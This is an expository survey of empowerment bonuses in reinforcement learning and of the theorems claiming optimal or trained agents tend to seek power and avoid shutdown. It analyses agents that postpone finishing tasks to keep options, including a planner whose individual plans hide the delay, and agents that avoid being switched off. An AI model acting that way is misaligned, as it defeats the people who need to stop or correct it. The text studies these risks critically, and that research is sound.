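Listing or sampling action sequences becomes impractical for a robot with many joints. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use learned skills instead, and the influence of those skills gives a lower bound on a state's empowerment. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains one policy to carry out distinguishable skills and another to find the states from which those skills are easiest to tell apart.

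Each skill is a random direction z, such as a point on a circle for a simulated ant. A neural network φ turns states into coordinates, and a skill scores well if the agent's coordinates move in the direction of z:

score(z) = z · [φ(later state) − φ(starting state)] / 0.1

The skill policy's reward is this score minus the logarithm of the average of e^score over many random skills. An outcome that fits every skill equally well therefore earns nothing. The network learns from pairs of states separated by a random number of steps, so the skills have to produce effects that last longer than one step.

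As in ordinary reinforcement learning, another network learns to predict how much reward a skill will earn from a given state. The average of its predictions over eight random skills is the empowerment estimate, which serves as the reward for the second policy. In theory, this average is a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment, even if the network that identifies skills makes mistakes. Ji and colleagues also prove that each round of training never reduces the skills' influence, but the proof assumes a perfect network, and they note that this assumption doesn't hold in practice.

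In each training episode, the position-seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps, and then the agent carries out one random skill for the rest. The agent therefore practises its skills in the places it has learned to seek out, and the skills show how much it can do there.

Both of the agent's policies learn directly from experience in the simulator, using standard model-free algorithms. The agent doesn't plan with a learned world model, as Jung and colleagues' pendulum agent does, or train in imagination, as Dreamer does. In Crafter, the training program also copies the game state and runs extra skills from it, but these runs use the real simulator and only provide data for the network that identifies skills. The experiments therefore provide evidence about empowerment as an objective, but little about how a planner would pursue it.

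### An ant, a ball and three blocks

Ji and colleagues first tested SEE on a simulated four-legged ant in a walled arena with a ball. When the reward covered all 42 variables describing the ant and the ball, the position-seeking policy walked the ant to the centre and kept it there. The skills then moved the ant in different directions. When the reward covered only the ball's position, the first policy walked the ant to the ball, and the skills kicked or dribbled the ball around the arena. In a third task, a robot gripper was in a play area with three blocks in the corner. The position-seeking policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and kept it there until the skills knocked the blocks in different directions.

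The ant moves next to the ball and then kicks it, which Ji and colleagues describe as accruing power and then spending it. The position-seeking policy has no incentive to kick the ball. The ant does so only because the experiment switches after 100 steps to the skill policy, which has a different reward, effective empowerment. An agent that ran only the position-seeking policy would presumably stay next to the ball.

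The results were consistent across five training runs with different random seeds, each evaluated in 128 new environments. The older methods did worse, but Ji and colleagues had to reimplement them because no complete code was public. Their versions reproduced earlier results on a pendulum and a ball in a box, though some of the gap in the harder tasks could still come from the implementation.

The behaviour also depends heavily on the method. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, both from the usual starting position, the skills still worked from that position. But the position-seeking policy no longer reached the centre of the arena or went reliably to the blocks, presumably because the agent had never practised its skills in those places. When a more flexible network replaced the simple score, the ball visited only 280 of the 576 one-metre squares during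 training, down from 539. The ant's estimated empowerment was higher with the flexible network, even though its behaviour was worse.

### Gathering, building and survival in Crafter

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and defeating a zombie. SEE consistently reached 7 to 8 of them per episode without being rewarded for any. The best earlier method based on intrinsic rewards reached about 5.5. Ji and colleagues state that both methods trained for one billion steps. However, their list of settings gives two billion for SEE, plus nearly as many to train the network that identifies skills, so it's unclear whether the two methods were trained equally.

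The count covers the whole episode, including up to 900 steps in which the agent follows a random skill. In one example, the position-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in its first 100 steps. Across runs of different skills from that point, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy.

Another test makes it harder to attribute all of this to empowerment. Ji and colleagues subtract a term from the skill score that is necessary for a valid empowerment estimate but also discourages exploration. They left it out for the first 30 per cent of training and then phased it in. The agent unlocked far fewer achievements when they used the term from the beginning. It did best, unlocking more than nine, when they never used it, but its reward was then no longer an estimate of empowerment. Exploration early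 in training evidently contributed a good deal to the score.

The result also depended partly on what the reward measured. Ji and colleagues restricted it to 12 features of the agent's inventory because they didn't want the agent to learn skills such as lowering its own health. An agent rewarded for being able to change its inventory in many ways has an obvious reason to collect materials and tools. The resource gathering is still a real result, since no one told the agent which items to collect or how to make them. But it doesn't show that an agent with a broader measure of empowerment would also collect resources.

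Building is less directly connected to the reward, because walls aren't part of the inventory. Early in training, an agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house. Their main examples of tool use, building and survival each come from a single seed. They also show structures from selected episodes of the other four seeds, but don't report how often agents built them or whether the structures helped them survive. A simpler explanation for some of the building may be that placing a plant or table uses up materials, which changes the inventory and helps to distinguish one skill from another, even if the wall offers no protection.

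The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. The reward didn't count health, but a dead agent can't change its inventory, so it loses future reward by dying. Ji and colleagues also describe a comparison agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

The two agents would also treat danger differently. Suppose there is iron in a cave full of skeletons. An agent that earns a point for each step it survives has no reason to go in if it can live safely outside. An agent that seeks empowerment might accept some risk of dying to get the iron, because it could then make new tools.

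## Adding empowerment to an agent that has a task

Most designers have a task in mind and want empowerment to help with it. They can combine the two in three ways:

- A separate explorer maximises empowerment and collects data for the world model, while another policy learns the task.
- A permanent bonus adds empowerment to the task reward, so the agent trades one against the other for as long as it runs.
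- Potential-based shaping pays the agent for gaining options and charges it for losing them, so that the payments cancel out over an episode.

In the corridor, an explorer moves back and forth among the middle cells, but a task policy trained on the same world model can still reach Goal. An agent with a permanent bonus enters Goal only if the bonus is small enough. With shaping, entering Goal remains the best policy no matter how large the bonus is.

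### A separate explorer

Keller and colleagues used this arrangement to compare their 24 intrinsic rewards. Earlier comparisons had covered seven or eight. During exploration, neither the intrinsic reward nor the task reward could adjust the world model directly, so an intrinsic reward affected the model only through the data the explorer collected.

This limits the bonus's effect on the finished agent. The task policy gets no reward for keeping options open, so it keeps them open only where that helps with the task. The bonus can still leave gaps in the world model's training data. For example, an explorer that seeks empowerment avoids absorbing states, so the data includes few of them. If the task's reward is in an absorbing state, as it is at Goal in the corridor, the agent may not learn that the reward is there.

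The researchers ranked the 24 rewards from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) and averaged each reward's ranks over six settings. These were Craftax seen as images, a simulated walking robot observed through its joint sensors, and the same robot observed through a camera, each before and after the agent could practise the task. For each family, they kept the four rewards and the type of world model that did best.

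| Family | Rewards tested | Average rank score of the best four |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | 83 |
| State coverage (entropy) | 4 | 65 |
| Competence, including four versions of empowerment | 11 | 53 |

The scores of all 24 rewards average 50 by construction, so the best competence rewards were barely above average. The researchers chose the top four competence rewards from the largest pool of candidates, using the same results they then reported, which should have helped their scores. The scores only rank the methods, so they don't show how much worse the competence rewards were.

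The walking robot helps separate the effect of images from the effect of a harder game. The explorer collected data in an environment meant for learning to stand, and task policies then learned to stand, walk and run. With a camera instead of joint sensors, competence methods did much worse at transferring to the new tasks, while curiosity and coverage methods still transferred well. In Craftax, competence methods did better with world models that don't reconstruct the image, but curiosity methods still did best. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored with a curiosity reward called Never Give Up scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9.

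How much this says about empowerment depends on what the four versions measured.

| Version | What the explorer earned | How it differs from empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The improvement in predicting the next state from knowing the action | Measures the explorer's own actions, without looking for the most influential ones |
| Potential | The capacity of a learned linear channel with Gaussian noise | Covers a single action and assumes a linear channel |
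| Process | The information in the explorer's actions, estimated from 16 samples | Doesn't look for the most influential actions |
| Progress | The present capacity estimate minus that of a slowly updated copy | Rewards a change in the estimate, which needn't mean more control |

Only the "potential" version rewards the explorer for an estimate of channel capacity, and it looks one step ahead. The explorer adds up its rewards over 15 imagined steps, plus a critic's estimate of what follows, but Keller and colleagues point out for the "process" version that a sum of one-step rewards isn't the capacity of a longer interaction. The family score doesn't show how each of the four did, and the 24 rewards don't include SEE, the method that gathered resources in Crafter. The study is good evidence that current competence rewards work poorly for collecting data from images, but weaker evidence about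 empowerment over many steps.

### A permanent bonus

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put both objectives into one equation:

V(s) = max over π and q of E[ α R(s, a) + β ln( q(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) ) + γ V(s′) ]

Here α weights the task, β weights empowerment, π is the agent's policy, and q is a decoder that predicts the action from the states before and after it. With the best decoder, the average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the ordinary Bellman equation, while α = 0 and β = 1 gives an agent that maximises the sum of its one-step influence over the future. In a gridworld, this sum was high where many other states were within reach and low near corners and dead ends, much like empowerment over several steps.

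The equation is harder to solve than Bellman's because the best policy depends on the decoder and the best decoder depends on the policy. Leibfried and colleagues solve it with two nested loops. The inner loop runs Blahut-Arimoto updates in which each action's score also includes its task reward and the value of the state it leads to. The outer loop updates the state values. They prove that the equation has exactly one set of optimal values and that the procedure converges to it.

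The bonus in this equation is effective empowerment, so the agent has to vary its actions to receive it. In cell 3 of the corridor, moving Right gives a reward of 1 and moving Left gives none. If nothing after this decision counts and α = 1, the best policy moves Right more than 99.99 per cent of the time when β = 0.1, 88 per cent when β = 0.5, and 73 per cent when β = 1. The rest of the time it moves Left, away from the goal, because an agent that always moves Right has no effective empowerment.

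Leibfried and colleagues also built a version without this side effect. It first trains an empowerment-seeking policy, then calculates how much influence that policy would have in each state and adds the result to the task reward. The agent then earns the bonus for being in a state, whatever it does there.

They tested both versions on simulated robots, with ten runs per method. Neural networks learned the decoder and a one-step world model, which the joint version needs to predict the results of actions the current policy might take. On three pendulum tasks, both versions did better early in training than standard algorithms without a world model. The joint version also sped up early learning for a four-legged ant, and the state bonus did the same for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid.

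The joint version finished ahead of two of the standard algorithms on nearly every task, but not consistently ahead of the third, soft actor-critic. Adding the state bonus to soft actor-critic did not always help. Soft actor-critic already rewards the entropy of the agent's actions, and the joint bonus becomes that same entropy if the decoder always guesses uniformly. So on these robots, counting only actions with recognisable effects did not reliably improve final results compared with counting all actions.

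Leibfried and colleagues weren't surprised, because a task's highest rewards may be in states with little empowerment, so the two rewards can conflict. They suggest changing the balance between the two rewards during training. Another way to reduce the conflict is to choose what the bonus measures. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has to move a can to a waste bin. In one layout, the quickest solution takes 15 steps and starts with fetching a picking tool, but the task doesn't reward the agent for fetching it. Their bonus measures only how many positions the agent could move the can to, so it guides the agent towards places where the tool is useful.

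### Choosing what the world model represents

Empowerment can also help decide what a world model keeps from a camera image. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2022) presents InfoPower, an agent designed for scenes full of irrelevant movement. Its world model compresses each image into a code Z, without learning to reconstruct the image. Training makes the code as informative about the image as possible, subject to the constraint that it must be good enough for predicting the next code Z′, the task reward and the action the agent has just taken. The action-prediction part is the empowerment term, I(A; Z′ | Z).

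The code is too small to hold everything in the image. The constraint gives priority to whatever the agent's actions affect, such as the robot's limbs, and leaves only the remaining space for the background. Since the code must also predict the reward, training favors keeping information about things that the agent can't influence but the task depends on. For example, a model trained on empowerment alone could drop a weather forecast, but this one would keep it if the robot were rewarded for fetching an umbrella.

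InfoPower also uses the same term as a permanent bonus for the policy. In both uses, the term measures the influence of the actions the policy takes, and InfoPower does not search for the most influential ones.

The researchers tested InfoPower on simulated robots in front of videos that changed every 50 steps. Some videos showed a robot like the one the agent controlled, so the agent couldn't just ignore anything robot-shaped. After a million steps, InfoPower earned up to 20 per cent more reward than competing methods, including Dreamer. When the researchers removed the bonus from the policy but kept the empowerment term in the world model, performance fell, mainly during the first 200,000 steps and on tasks with sparse rewards.

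The bonus therefore helped with early exploration. In the version without the bonus, empowerment affects what the agent perceives but gives it no incentive to seek influence, because the policy maximises only the task reward.

### An agent that stops short of its goal

A designer can also set a minimum for task performance and let the agent maximise empowerment within that limit. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define the influence that remains as

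max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | s), subject to expected Q(s, A) ≥ Q̄

where Q(s, A) is the total task reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence A and then behaves optimally, and Q̄ is the lowest acceptable average. In practice, they choose a weight μ on the task, from which a limit for each state follows. A higher μ makes the agent more goal-directed.

This measures how much the task and empowerment conflict. In a nine-by-nine grid, the agent lost one point for each step until it reached the goal, and one move in five took it sideways. With no weight on the task, two-step empowerment averaged 1.34 nats, and the action sequences that produced that figure lost the agent 1.78 points on average. As the task weight μ grew, both numbers fell to nearly zero. In a larger maze, the agent had the least influence left when it was on a direct route to the goal, especially near the goal, where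 few good alternatives remained.

To choose an action, the agent compares the states it could move to by adding μ times each state's task value to the information available there. In one test, the shortest way to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where empowerment is low. With μ = 0.03, the agent walked to the tunnel's entrance and stopped. With μ = 0.04, it stopped one cell inside. With μ = 0.17, it reached the goal from every starting point.

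The agent that stopped would have gone on losing a point per step forever. Its calculation didn't include this endless loss because Q is computed as if the agent will behave optimally after the next few steps. Each time, the agent counted only the points lost to a short delay, judged that the extra options outweighed them, and then repeated the calculation.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani think stopping makes some sense, because it leaves the agent in a good position if someone gives it a new goal. They tested this on a larger grid, where the more empowered agent took a detour around a tunnel. After five to eight steps, the goal jumped to a random location. Over 10,000 trials, the agent on the detour reached the new goal about as quickly as one that had taken the shortest route, or slightly faster. But the comparison started only when the goal moved, so it left out the extra steps the detour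 would have taken if the goal had stayed put.

The method has a clearer benefit when two goals are equally available. In another grid, the agent kept to a central path that served both goals and committed to one only when it had to. The weight μ then affected its choice. With μ = 10.2, it crossed cells where it often slipped. With μ = 6.7, it took the other route, accepting a small penalty to keep control of its movements. All of these agents planned with an exact model, so the experiments don't show what effect errors in a learned model would have.

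### How small a bonus makes waiting pay

A small empowerment bonus can be enough to stop an agent from finishing its task. In an invented example, the agent can either finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait where it can reach four states, which gives a bonus of β ln 4 (about 1.386β) per step. The discount factor is 0.99.

Waiting forever is worth β ln 4 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 138.6β, which is more than 1 once β exceeds about 0.0072. Waiting for k steps and then finishing is worth

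0.99ᵏ · 1 + (1 − 0.99ᵏ) · 138.6β

This is a weighted average of the values of finishing now and waiting forever, so finishing after a delay never beats the better of the two. With β = 0.005 the agent finishes at once, and with β = 0.01 it never finishes. At the threshold between these behaviors, the bonus for one step of waiting is only a hundredth of the reward for finishing.

The threshold is (1 − γ)/ln 4, so it falls as the agent gives more weight to the future. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, it would be about 0.0022.

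Without discounting, the threshold disappears. Suppose an agent replans at every step with a receding horizon of ten steps. Finishing now is worth 1, but waiting for nine steps and finishing on the tenth is worth 1 + 9β ln 4, which is more for any positive β. The agent waits one step, plans again, and finds that the best time to finish is again the tenth step, so it never finishes. Unless β is above 0.72, every plan includes finishing the task, so inspecting the plans alone would not reveal the problem.

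Several changes to the task would make the agent finish it. With a fixed deadline, the agent would finish at the last moment. With a penalty of more than β ln 4 for each step of waiting, it would finish immediately. It would also finish if it then began a new task from an equally good position, because the incentive to wait comes from the options that the agent loses at the end. The same calculation applies if the episode ends because someone switches the agent off.

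Other bonuses can cause the same problem in learning agents. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained an agent on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach a flag on a hill. The agent loses a point per step, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. They added a bonus for being far from the bottom of the valley. At first this helped the car climb higher, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the bonus.

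### A bonus that cancels out

Potential-based shaping uses the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), here with Φ(s) equal to β times the empowerment of state s. Over an episode of T steps, the payments in between cancel, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total as

shaped return = task return + γᵀ Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, because the agent can't influence its starting state. The best policy therefore stays the same.

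In the waiting example, each step of waiting now gives a reward of −0.01β ln 4, and finishing gives 1 − β ln 4. An agent that waits for k steps and then finishes gets a total of 0.99ᵏ − β ln 4, so finishing at once is best whatever β is. Without discounting, the total is 1 − β ln 4 no matter when the agent finishes, so waiting makes no difference, just as in the task without a bonus.

A planner with a short horizon also needs the potential set to zero at the end of each plan. Otherwise, if the ten-step planner waits through its whole horizon, its shaping rewards add up to zero, because its last planned state keeps its potential. Zero is more than 1 − β ln 4 when β is above 0.72, so the planner would still wait. With the potential set to zero, waiting throughout totals −β ln 4, which is always less than 1 − β ln 4. A planner that estimates the value beyond its horizon can get the same result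 by subtracting Φ from that estimate.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the general condition for tasks of limited length: the potential must be zero in every state where an episode can end. Empowerment is already zero in an absorbing state, but an episode can also end elsewhere, for example at a time limit. Suppose an agent can end its episode in a cupboard for a reward of 1 or in an open field for 0.9. With β = 0.1, if nobody sets the field's potential to zero, the leftover potential is 0.1 × ln 5 ≈ 0.16, enough to make the agent choose the field.

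An agent's empowerment estimates also change as its world model improves. A 2012 proof covers potentials that change over time, but Lidayan and colleagues note that it does not cover tasks divided into episodes. They recommend updating a learned potential only between episodes.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert an existing intrinsic reward into a potential-based one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the agent collects the intrinsic reward as usual, and the full amount is subtracted at the last step of the episode. This leaves the best policy unchanged if the intrinsic reward at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. In two gridworlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and sometimes sped up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic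 Motivation* (2024) develops the method further and notes that an agent with an optimal policy can't exploit the converted reward.

Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. Murphy reports a 2003 result that, for an agent that stores a separate value for each state, shaping is equivalent to starting those values at Φ. With empowerment as the potential, the agent would start by guessing that states with many options are valuable, then correct the guess where it is wrong for the task. The benefit depends on how good the guess is. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it also depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on any constant added to the potential.

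In Mountain Car, turning the distance bonus into shaping removed the incentive to avoid the flag but did not speed up learning. Lidayan and colleagues suspect that the agent soon lost the reward it gained on the way up, because the car has to roll down again to gain momentum. With a potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, which never falls, the agent explored further and learned to reach the flag sooner. Empowerment could have the same weakness as distance whenever the way to a goal is through a narrow passage, since the agent would be penalized for the options it gives up on entering.

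A shaping term may no longer work as shaping if another term in the objective cancels part of it. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) uses empowerment as the potential Φ for an agent that infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The policy also minimises an error term that contains Φ(s). In the paper's derivation, this cancels the −Φ(s) of the shaping term and leaves a permanent bonus proportional to Φ(s′) at every step.

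That bonus seems to have helped when conditions changed. The researchers learned a reward from demonstrations by a healthy four-legged robot and used it to train one with two disabled legs. The disabled robot scored 348, compared with 176 for the best earlier method and 433 for a robot trained on the true reward. When the agent only had to imitate the expert under unchanged conditions, the method did about as well as the better earlier methods. These experiments tested a permanent bonus, so they don't show how well true shaping with empowerment would work.

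### Whether current agents use such a bonus

Dreamer, the standard world-model agent, doesn't use an empowerment bonus by default. In the configuration that Keller and colleagues describe, an agent trained on a task maximises the predicted task reward plus a small bonus, with a weight of 0.0003, for the entropy of its actions. This bonus rewards random actions whether or not they have any effect, and it isn't part of the return that the critic learns to predict. It therefore makes the agent's choices slightly more random but doesn't reward it for reaching states with more options, so it can't create the incentive to wait.

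Keller and colleagues had to add their empowerment rewards to Dreamer as a separate module. They describe TD-MPC2, another well-known world-model agent, as learning from predictions of its own codes, rewards and values, and they mention no bonus for influence. This description is brief, so it is weaker evidence than the full configuration they give for Dreamer. Other agents of 2025 and 2026 could still have an empowerment bonus, especially those whose developers haven't published their training objectives.

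## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

An agent can gather options without being rewarded for them, because they help with some other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned part of it into theorems about Markov decision processes.

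### Power as average attainable value

Their main example is a world with eight states. The agent starts at a fork and can shut down, go left or go right. Shutdown is an absorbing state. On the right, an entrance leads to two states, R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either one or move between them. On the left, an entrance leads to L1, where the agent can stay, and L2, which it must leave at once. The agent can't return to the fork.

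To compare these positions, Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V* is the value of state s under the best policy for a reward function R, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

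Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward forever, so the shutdown state's POWER is the mean, 1/2. In R1, the agent can compare two rewards and settle wherever the reward is higher. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so R1's POWER is 2/3. L1's POWER is in between, at about 0.59 for γ = 0.9, because the agent can collect L2's reward only every other step.

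These numbers depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one included rewards being shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a comparison that holds whatever reward functions one starts from.

### What "most reward functions" means

In these theorems, an orbit is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging one reward function's values among the states. "Most reward functions favour A over B" means that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour A as strictly favour B.

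The simplest orbit has a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven, which gives eight versions. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, one version favours shutdown and four favour entering a room, two on each side. The other three make no difference, because the rewarded state is the fork or an entrance, which the agent can't keep visiting. Left and right tie in this orbit, which the definition allows, and no orbit has more versions that favour left than right.

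The proof pairs versions of the reward function. If a version makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts gives a version that makes right better. No two versions share a partner under this swap, so the versions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

### The conditions for keeping options open

One of the theorems applies at every discount rate. It compares two actions and requires that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available after the smaller action into one available after the larger. The timing has to match as well, because a future here includes how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. If it's also true that no third action leads to the states reachable through these two, most reward functions favour the larger action. The larger action also tends to lead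 to more POWER, provided the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the smaller one.

The matching requirement is so strict that the theorem doesn't apply to cell 1 of the corridor, although moving Right there plainly leaves more options open. Moving Left puts the agent in Off, where it stays. Moving Right takes it to cell 2, where it has to keep moving, so no future on that side consists of one step followed by staying put. If the agent could stand still in cell 2, swapping the rewards of Off and cell 2 would provide the match.

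### Why average-reward agents avoid shutdown

A second theorem avoids the timing problem by assuming that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the case of γ = 1. Only the agent's long-run pattern then matters, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. If one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. The theorem also requires that the patterns in these two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be optimal.

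The result about shutdown is a corollary. If an agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, most reward functions don't favour ending up in any particular one of them. Off and Goal are two such states, so the corollary applies to the corridor. When a single cell gives reward, only one version in five sends the agent to Off. Since the agent can't leave an absorbing state, it can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

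The same reasoning applies to Goal, since most reward functions give the agent no reason to enter it either. It also applies to a spot in the middle of a room, but a robot can pass through that spot.

Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as a larger example. If the player runs into the adjacent ghost, the game ends in a single final state, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of these functions resemble the game's actual scoring.

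Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. A counterexample in their appendix shows that the action with more POWER is not always optimal for more reward functions.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs cover optimal agents in worlds with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. Few real tasks meet these conditions. Randomness can also break the required symmetry. If moves fail 10 per cent of the time in one room and 11 per cent in the other, relabelling no longer produces an exact copy, though the practical difference is tiny.

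Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result only for average reward. They show that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether results about optimal behaviour also extend to discount rates near 1.

The most disputed assumption is that every permutation of rewards across states counts equally, since designers don't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to write a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

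### Agents that don't behave optimally

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It considers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one group of outcomes to another if every setting that leads to the first group can be permuted into one that leads to the second. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then in each orbit (the set of all permutations of a given setting), at least n times as many settings lead to the second group as to the first.

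In the simplified Pac-Man example, the game can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the ghost the highest value, and the other four give it to a fruit. An agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to be retargetable. An algorithm that tries actions at random and then repeats the one that scored highest is retargetable, but one that always takes the same action is not.

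The result can reverse depending on whether the settings assign rewards to actions or to later outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions. Suppose it dies unless it moves down. If the rewards are attached to actions, four in five permutations favour a fatal action. If they are attached to later outcomes, most permutations favour moving down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes.

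The tendency also depends on the agent's ability. The game has far more screens outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that perfectly maximised the reward of the screen at step 1,000 would leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to get out, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable. They describe the further step to real-world agents that seek power as partly speculation.

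### A planner with a short horizon and an imperfect model

Standard POWER measures what an agent could achieve with the best policy, even if that policy involves picking the winning lottery ticket. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a variant that instead uses the policy the agent would actually come up with for each reward function.

One example is a choice between two rooms with an astronomical number of possible actions. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, two of the actions each lead to a different rare end state, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, standard POWER is 2/3 in the left room and 3/4 in the right. But an agent that built its model by trying random actions has almost certainly never found the two rare end states. Such an agent knows of only one outcome in the right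 room, worth 1/2 on average, so it has more usable power in the left room.

Before the agent enters either room, its usable POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the end states at will, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. The agent can therefore gain power by improving its model.

The theorems don't cover this variant, but the counting argument can be applied to a planner if the count includes only what the planner can foresee. For example, suppose the corridor agent is in cell 1 and one of the five cells gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there.

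| Steps the planner looks ahead | Versions that favour Off | Versions that favour moving Right | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A planner that looks one step ahead has no tendency to avoid Off in this orbit. The tendency appears when it looks two steps ahead and is complete at three, which is far enough to reach Goal. A learned estimate of the value beyond the horizon, like Dreamer's critic, can have the same effect as looking further ahead.

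Turner and Tadepalli's results cover an exhaustive search to a fixed depth that scores each plan by its final outcome. But they describe a single choice of plan, and a receding-horizon planner replans at every step. Its behaviour can therefore differ from every plan it made along the way, as happened with the planner that postponed its task each time it replanned.

Errors in the model change which options the planner counts. If the training data contain no shutdowns, the model may predict that pressing the off switch has no effect, in which case the planner has no reason to protect the switch. If the model wrongly predicts a large building behind a locked door, many reward functions will favour opening the door. No theorem gives the size of these effects. The argument for shutdown avoidance is strongest for a planner that correctly predicts what shutdown does and plans far enough ahead to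 account for the options it would lose.

### Goals that training leaves open

Training rules out many reward functions, so a count over all permutations could be misleading. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the reward functions that fit what the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" fit this behaviour equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

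Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the trained agent is in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of unvisited states, so permuting them doesn't affect how well a reward function fits the training. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a state the agent can keep revisiting makes carrying on better. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

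A state qualifies only if the expected number of visits, discounted by γ, exceeds one. For example, a state that the agent reaches on its third step and on every second step after that qualifies when γ is above about 0.71. A planner without discounting would need to look at least five steps ahead to count two visits.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit. No state seen in training can be reachable from the new state. Rewards are never negative, and shutdown is rewarded only once, so the agent loses nothing by continuing. An agent that lost a point for every step would often do better to shut down. And if training had included shutdowns, it might no longer be possible to swap their reward with that of other states. Krakovna and Kramar call for work that relaxes these assumptions and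 checks how likely they are to hold.

### Is the result trivial?

If power means the ability to get what one wants, it is unsurprising that agents want it. Turner conceded in an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, that one of the links he had shown was "a bit tautological." Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines instrumental convergence without assuming a Markov decision process. It finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices for later, but it finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. It concludes that these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

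In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He considers an agent that has random preferences and maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values the outcomes.

| How position X compares with position Y | What an agent with random preferences chooses |
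|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | X more often than Y |
| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range | X almost certainly |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more, after relabelling outcomes | X at least as often as Y |
| Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range, after relabelling outcomes | X more often than Y |

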